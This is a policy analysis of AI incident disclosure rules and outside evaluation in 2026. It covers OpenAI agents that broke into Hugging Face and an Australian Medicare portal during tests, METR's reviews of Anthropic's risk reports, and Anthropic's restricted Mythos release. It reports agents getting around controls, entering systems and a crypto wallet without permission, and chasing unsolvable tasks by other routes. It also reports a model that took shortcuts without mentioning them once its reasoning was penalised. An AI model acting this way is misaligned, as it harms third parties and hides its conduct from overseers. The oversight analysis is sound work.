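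The freeze's most serious weakness is its length. California's legislators began rewriting SB 53 less than a year after it took effect because models had advanced faster than they expected. If a federal law had frozen state rules in January 2026, California could not have responded to that summer's incidents until 2029, and Congress would have had to respond instead. ARI raised a related objection in 2025 to using SB 53 as the national standard. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends updates each year but cannot make them, and ARI wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce binding standards.

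Congress could also set a minimum and let states go further. SB 53 already allows a version of this, since the Office of Emergency Services can accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own. Developers would avoid duplicate paperwork, and states could still act if the federal rule proved too weak. A federal minimum would not satisfy people who object to one state setting terms for the whole country.

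By December 2026, no member of Congress had formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. According to Newsweek, some of the rules California is considering might conflict with the draft if Congress adopted it unchanged. Even the possibility of preemption could influence developers, since a company that expects Congress to override AB 1 has less reason to prepare for state-assigned evaluators.

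## Incident disclosure after OpenAI's agents breached outside systems

The reporting rules in California and the EU had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) entered outside systems without permission. The best-documented cases involve Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of working out what had happened, but took at least four weeks to tell Australia.

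| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | July 11 | June 19 |
| OpenAI knew | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 21 | September 10 |
| Other authorities learned | Before OpenAI knew | About September 19 |
| Public learned | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | By September 24 |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. The company was running cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff opened an incident the next day. They fixed the problems they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. The leaders of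 that response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The authorities had received a report before either company understood what was happening, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

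OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the incident, but it had little choice about publishing because Hugging Face had already gone public and was trying to identify the culprit. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody outside had noticed a break-in.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent entered the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs.

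On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

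Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

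The break-in became public about 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took about 14 to make it public. During those 29 days, OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face break-in, while the victim of this one still did not know about it. A legal deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the incident could have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting. California's 15-day deadline would have cut that time by at least two weeks, and the five-day deadline in the EU's Code would have cut it by at least three.

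### The 19 published cases

OpenAI did not publish every incident it knew about. On September 4, outside researchers reported that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing these incidents.

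On September 16, OpenAI published six cases, its first under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On October 6, Altman said that more would follow, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest four. All four took place in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three until August or September. It marked two as "critical". In one of these, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In a less serious case, on June 26, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

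The earliest of the 19 cases dates from January and the latest from October 6, but most happened in May or June. OpenAI often took months to find an incident, so in mid-October it might not yet have found many of those from August and September. The smaller number of known cases after July, when the company tightened its controls, therefore might not mean that its agents behaved better.

The page also leaves out information that outsiders would need to check it. OpenAI did not name the government whose hospital data its agent took, and did not immediately answer Fortune's question about it, so readers cannot ask that government when it found out. They also cannot tell how many incidents OpenAI has found but decided not to publish.

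### What the law required

California officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in because it fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the law's provision on models that deceive their developers could have covered it.

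OpenAI's agents got around its controls and communicated through channels it had not approved. But evading a control does not necessarily mean deceiving the people who run it, and the state evidently did not think this provision applied.

The result is odd given how supporters had described SB 53. While it was still a bill, a California State Senate press release listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, and the Hugging Face break-in fits both descriptions.

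The EU's rules probably applied to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office. The rules are a poor fit for the wiki posts, which did no obvious damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the posts do not clearly fit any of the Code's categories of serious incident.

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. The incident caused no known injury, so it would not have met California's definition. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, but its criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI system enters a computer without permission, a question the law firm Sparke Helmore examines. The EU's rules probably did not cover a break-in by an unreleased model on another continent. Other published cases in which nobody was hurt and the damage was small would also fall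 outside most of California's definition.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's own staff investigate an incident and then assess whether any law requires a report. The framework describes no outside review of incidents OpenAI decides not to report.

The law therefore explains little of what the public learned. OpenAI published its account of the break-in after Hugging Face had announced it, and promised a disclosure framework after outside researchers had exposed the wiki posts. OpenAI found the Medicare case, and probably many of the others, by searching old records. No reporting rule clearly required that search, but the company had strong reasons to do it after the Hugging Face incident.

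### What the incident changed by itself

OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, two days before it publicly disclosed its role. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused other research that could run code or reach the internet. Publicity cannot have caused OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and any competent company would probably have taken the other two steps after finding that its agents had gained control of part of its research network.

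No outsider knew about the July 4 outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing within days. Its response after July 19 was far more drastic, but it had also discovered something far more serious, and by July 20 it knew that another company was a victim. Comparing the two responses therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from being watched and how much came from understanding the danger.

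On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and earn rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability under the company's safety framework.

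These reasons are separate, because OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the break-in. Astra's abilities would probably have led to stricter controls even if the July tests had gone smoothly. But in a later post, OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. No law appears to have forced either decision. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

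OpenAI's new safeguards include monitoring all training and testing in which its stronger models can use tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It already had similar monitoring in July but had not applied it to these tests.

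### What publicity added

Publicity had a clearer effect on other companies. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found break-ins by its own models. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). That month, OpenAI described incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

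Anthropic also cut its internal tests off from the live internet. OpenAI's disclosure contributed to this decision, because Anthropic might not have found its own break-ins so soon without it. OpenAI has blocked live internet access during training and testing too, but its own incidents gave it enough reason to do so. However, Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's pause in training, and said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

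The disclosure page is largely a product of publicity. OpenAI could have repaired its test environments without telling anyone, but it set up the page after the Hugging Face incident and promised formal standards the day after the researchers published their report on the wiki. It published its first six cases under the new framework before the Senate hearing on September 30, so the hearing could have prompted them only if OpenAI was preparing for it.

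Private notice prompted repairs in Australia without publicity. Services Australia began fixing its portal after it read OpenAI's email, more than a week before the public knew. The government also set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies and gained a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. Ministers could have ordered a review in private, but legislation needs public support, and voters can understand a break-in at Medicare more easily than a hypothetical risk.

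### Mistakes that other developers can learn from

Other companies that run similar tests can learn from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to get the answer. Another developer could remove impossible tasks, or reward its agents for giving up on them, without first having a similar incident.

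Google disclosed a different kind of mistake in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly but more often took them without mentioning them, which made the behaviour harder to see without necessarily reducing it.

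Google's rivals read the same kind of reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's new monitoring depends heavily on it. A company that made Google's mistake without noticing could see fewer alarms and conclude that its model had become safer.

No incident law would have required Google to publish this mistake, since nobody was hurt and no system was breached. The mistake was also fairly comfortable to admit, because it supported an existing policy. Google presented it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The disclosure is weaker evidence that Google would publish an error that made its safety work look careless.

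### Whether reporting duties punish candour

Companies already have reasons to keep quiet about safety problems. Jack Clark of Anthropic praised OpenAI for an earlier post about safety problems with an internal model, and said there were "many counter-incentives" to publishing such information. OpenAI reportedly kept that post off its official account because it feared people would see it as self-promotional hype, according to Mowshowitz.

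A legal duty to disclose incidents could make companies less candid. A report might become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers would have a reason to make it as short and vague as possible. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records, and it might have searched less thoroughly if it had expected a fine for every incident it found.

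SB 53 only partly addresses this worry. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which limits the embarrassment. But the reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and does not bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

OpenAI's experience suggests that companies face many of these consequences even when they have no duty to disclose. After it admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation, according to The Next Web. A rival that stayed silent about a similar incident would have avoided all of this. Requiring every developer to disclose would reduce the advantage of silence, if someone could catch the companies that broke the rule.

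The victims also reacted differently to fast and slow disclosure. The Record reports that on the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". Albanese complained specifically about the delay. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and a government may be harder to placate than a company in the same industry, but these cases give developers some reason to think that prompt disclosure will hurt them less than delay.

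The case for requiring companies to report break-ins is stronger than the case against it. The delay in telling Australia is documented, whereas nobody has yet identified a disclosure that a reporting law prevented. The requirement should cover unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt, and should penalise late reporting rather than the incident itself. Mistakes like Google's, by contrast, are hard to define in a statute, and requiring a company to report every failed training run would probably produce many reports with few useful lessons for regulators.

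A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee prompt disclosure. Services Australia must notify Australia's privacy regulator of certain data breaches, but auditors found that it sent 117 of its 165 notifications (71%) at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

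## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and other developers

A duty to report incidents does little if the developer never notices a problem or misjudges how serious it is. An outsider with access to the company's records might notice the problem. California's AB 1 would have the state embed evaluators in large developers, but for now outsiders get access only on terms the companies accept. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has worked under several sets of terms since 2025, and its experience is the best available evidence of what access can achieve when no law requires it.

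### Checking the company's own argument

METR's early work at Anthropic consisted of reviewing what the company had written about itself. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of its models sabotaging human efforts was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR welcomed the exercise but warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

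The following February, Anthropic shared another unredacted report about the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions and published both reviews. METR thought Anthropic had presented most of the evidence clearly.

In May, METR was much more critical. It had reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating the company's research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and precision of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

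Much of the underlying evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer who starts from a company's report can find flaws in its argument, but the company has already chosen the subject and most of the evidence.

### Four companies and the right to leave quietly

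For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR chose to investigate whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR also asked each company what those models could do, how staff used them, how it monitored them and how quickly its AI was improving.

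Some of the answers were hard to check. Monitoring depends heavily on reading a model's reasoning, so METR needed to know whether the companies had trained their models to produce reasoning that merely looks legible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists among its evidence the companies' statements that they had not done so intentionally. Google disclosed in October that it had penalised a model's reasoning by mistake. An accident like that could make a model's reasoning less trustworthy without making such a statement false. METR also ran its own tests, including experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be.

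METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. But the companies could not block the public report. METR considers this an improvement on some earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments.

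But the companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to the overall assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier to recruit all four, but it meant that readers could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards. The report therefore lacked one of the main ways a disclosure can change conduct, which is to let people compare companies as Los Angeles diners could compare restaurants by their hygiene grades.

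METR's main finding was that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The assessment covered four companies over one month, rather than one model on its release date. METR intends to repeat it in late 2026. Regular assessments of this kind would cover internal deployment, which a system card published at release can easily miss.

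### A review that Anthropic could have vetoed

Five months later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's August report on the risk that its models would act against human intentions where the consequences would be severe. The reviewers saw the internal version of the report but did no wider investigation. Anthropic had more control this time and could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether.

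Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

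Anthropic used neither power, and METR published its criticism in full. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The general effect of a veto is hard to judge from this case, because a review that a company blocked might never become known, and an evaluator might soften its criticism in advance to avoid a veto.

### Access close to an employee's

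Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Akinai (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

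Anthropic kept a right to redact METR's report. The announcement lists two kinds of information that Anthropic cannot share publicly: material that could help malicious actors, and commercially sensitive material such as details of computing power or training. Outsiders need to understand those details to judge how fast a developer is moving. METR describes the right more broadly, as covering any non-public information in the report. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether its findings depend on what is missing.

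| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Internal models and non-public answers from four companies | Companies could leave silently or remove their non-public information, but could not block the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section (October 20) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
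| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research (November 5) | Internal data and documents, and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information but not veto the assessment, and METR could disclose the redactions |

Anthropic said the new access fulfilled a promise it had made in September to strengthen independent assessment. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic on August 12, so these pledges may explain why Anthropic formalised and announced the arrangement, but they cannot explain why METR came to the company.

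The announcement also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said that Anthropic was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. A developer with several evaluators can assign each one work in its area of expertise. The developer can also give more work to evaluators it finds agreeable, unless someone else chooses who does the work.

Anthropic has no obligation to treat every evaluator this way. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

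### Measuring how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The first result of the deeper access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was making Anthropic's research faster. That would be an early sign of recursive self-improvement. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also saw data on each stage of training, the computing power used for it, internal models' test scores, and forecasts for a future model.

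They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests into a single scale. The research group Epoch AI developed the index, and Anthropic maintains its own version. On that version, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Depending on how METR does the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

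Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. If the earlier figures were too low, Anthropic's apparent acceleration is partly a measurement error.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. But METR considers this guess substantially uncertain, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. With two and a half people, eleven weeks and a great deal of data, METR could establish that the pace of improvement had probably changed, but was much less sure by how much or why.

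METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public August report acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

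The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because it gave readers a firm answer when the company's own answer was doubtful. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

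### What the redactions left out

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the missing material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. This gap is serious because a company whose research has doubled in speed may be about to speed up much more or to stall, depending largely on such bottlenecks. METR reported that it had seen none that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check this without the analysis.

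Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures do. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The redactions may therefore hide good reasons for doubt as well as alarm.

The result falls well short of what Cotra had hoped for from outside investigations. Writing in September for herself and not for METR, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible and not just a verdict. Companies could then learn from each other's safety practices without private talks between competitors, which are legally and socially awkward. Scientists who do not profit from faster progress could join the debate about standards, and the public could judge the evaluators.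 Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they would no longer have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra regards METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face incident as fairly close to this ideal, although METR described its methods without publishing its prompts or code. A past incident is easier to describe in public than the methods a company is currently using to get ahead. Readers have to take much more of the November assessment on trust, and it addresses a more important question.

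On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy so that the committee could see the missing evidence. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

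Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne is right. Anthropic's stated concern was that competitors would benefit, and a confidential copy would benefit them only if somebody leaked it. The chance of a leak grows with every organisation that holds the material. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had separately probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But this risk is a reason to handle the material strictly rather than withhold it, and Anthropic had already accepted the same risk with METR.

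Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. The company can refuse a request, but a subpoena would be a legal order to hand the report over. Legislators would still need staff who could interpret it.

### What developers did differently

The best-documented change is a much larger search for incidents, which began before METR had reviewed Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company ran this search after its preparations for METR had turned up the January break-in. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, and the new one covered roughly 481 million. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The new search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

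Anthropic found the January break-in in August because of its work for METR, though it might eventually have found it anyway. The discovery led Anthropic to change its procedure and search far more widely.

Other changes at Anthropic have a weaker connection to METR. On August 31 the company described improvements to its security and alignment work, but it was still planning an independent review with METR, so its own incidents explain those improvements better. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the scope of its redactions and to how the company governs and reviews its risk reports. These came about three months after METR's critical May review, which may have contributed, but so may the company's experience of writing two earlier reports.

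METR had a clearer effect on what Anthropic acknowledges in public. In August the company said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In December it told Parliament that it "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions, including the estimate that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Its models had also advanced in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the public now has an estimate with a stated range instead of an assurance that the figure was below two.

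There is little sign so far that METR has affected decisions about training. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment and said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. METR's November findings may have strengthened the case for the delay, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown before then, in September.

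OpenAI has also given outside researchers access. In October, they reported weaknesses in its internal safety monitoring as part of a project listed in METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses that affected production.

### Whether METR is enough of a check

METR's own reports contain most of the evidence its critics need. METR depends on the developers for access, and it has acknowledged that this influenced how it designed its spring assessment and which redactions it contested. One reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR also cannot make a company act on an unwelcome conclusion. It thought that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold in July, but Anthropic decides what its own thresholds mean and what to do about them.

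METR defends its independence partly by pointing to its finances. It is funded by donations, and its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic did not pay for the November assessment, although it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. On funding, METR is better placed than the auditors in Gujarat, whose clients chose and paid them. Anthropic similarly wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially.

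Funding alone doesn't make an evaluator independent, because even a well-funded one has nothing to evaluate if every developer shuts it out. METR's record is better evidence of its independence. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, and Anthropic still let METR staff work inside the company from August. In October, while they were there, METR judged Anthropic's misalignment report inadequate. An evaluator afraid of losing access would probably not have published either review in that form. But this record involves only one developer, which wanted outside scrutiny and had staked some of its reputation on getting it. A developer with more to hide could have withdrawn from the spring assessment without anyone knowing.

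Cotra's more general reply is that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. This works only to the extent that the developer allows the evidence to be published. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that an outside scientist would want to examine, so the people best able to judge METR's work were at METR and Anthropic.

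Anthropic's defence of those redactions deserves some weight. If METR's evidence reveals how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help other developers do so and increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and no outsider can tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR's right to disclose that a redaction exists is useful, but it does not include the power to overrule one. A regulator or a second evaluator who could read the full text and rule on disputed passages would help to distinguish the two purposes.

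Bank examiners work inside the firms they assess, with access similar to METR's at Anthropic, but they also have powers that METR lacks. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, whose business is too complex and confidential to judge from published accounts. A bank cannot refuse to admit them or end the arrangement when it dislikes their conclusions. They can demand records, and their agency can order the bank to change how it operates. National banks fund much of this supervision through compulsory fees, so an examiner's budget does not depend on pleasing a particular bank.

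METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it publishes its conclusions. Examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors and journalists usually cannot learn what they found. Examiners also do not always use their legal powers effectively. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had found weaknesses in how it managed its risks but, by the Fed's own account, did not do enough to make it fix them quickly. Still, examiners have decades of experience with bank failures and fairly settled ways of measuring whether a bank can pay its debts, and METR has nothing comparable. As Cotra points out, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

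A law such as AB 1 could stop developers from refusing evaluators, but it could not create enough qualified people to do the work. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company. If the state required evaluators at every large developer at once, it would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that METR and the developers are trying to hire.

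## Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the rules on who gets access

METR's staff could study unreleased models from inside Anthropic, but most outsiders can examine a model only once its developer lets them use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability, though no law required this. Two months later the US government imposed its own restrictions on the model's successors.

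### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and said it had no plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

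Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard about it.

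On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

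A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone and called its safeguards "robust enough". Anyone relying on the company's June 2 post would have expected a longer wait, though the company may have been finishing its tests that day.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners, has fewer safeguards against hacking. In Fable 5, the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

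### Whether the hacking ability justified the restriction

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored about as well on several hacking tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of it).

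Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some comparisons in which the two models had seemed equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both scored near the maximum.

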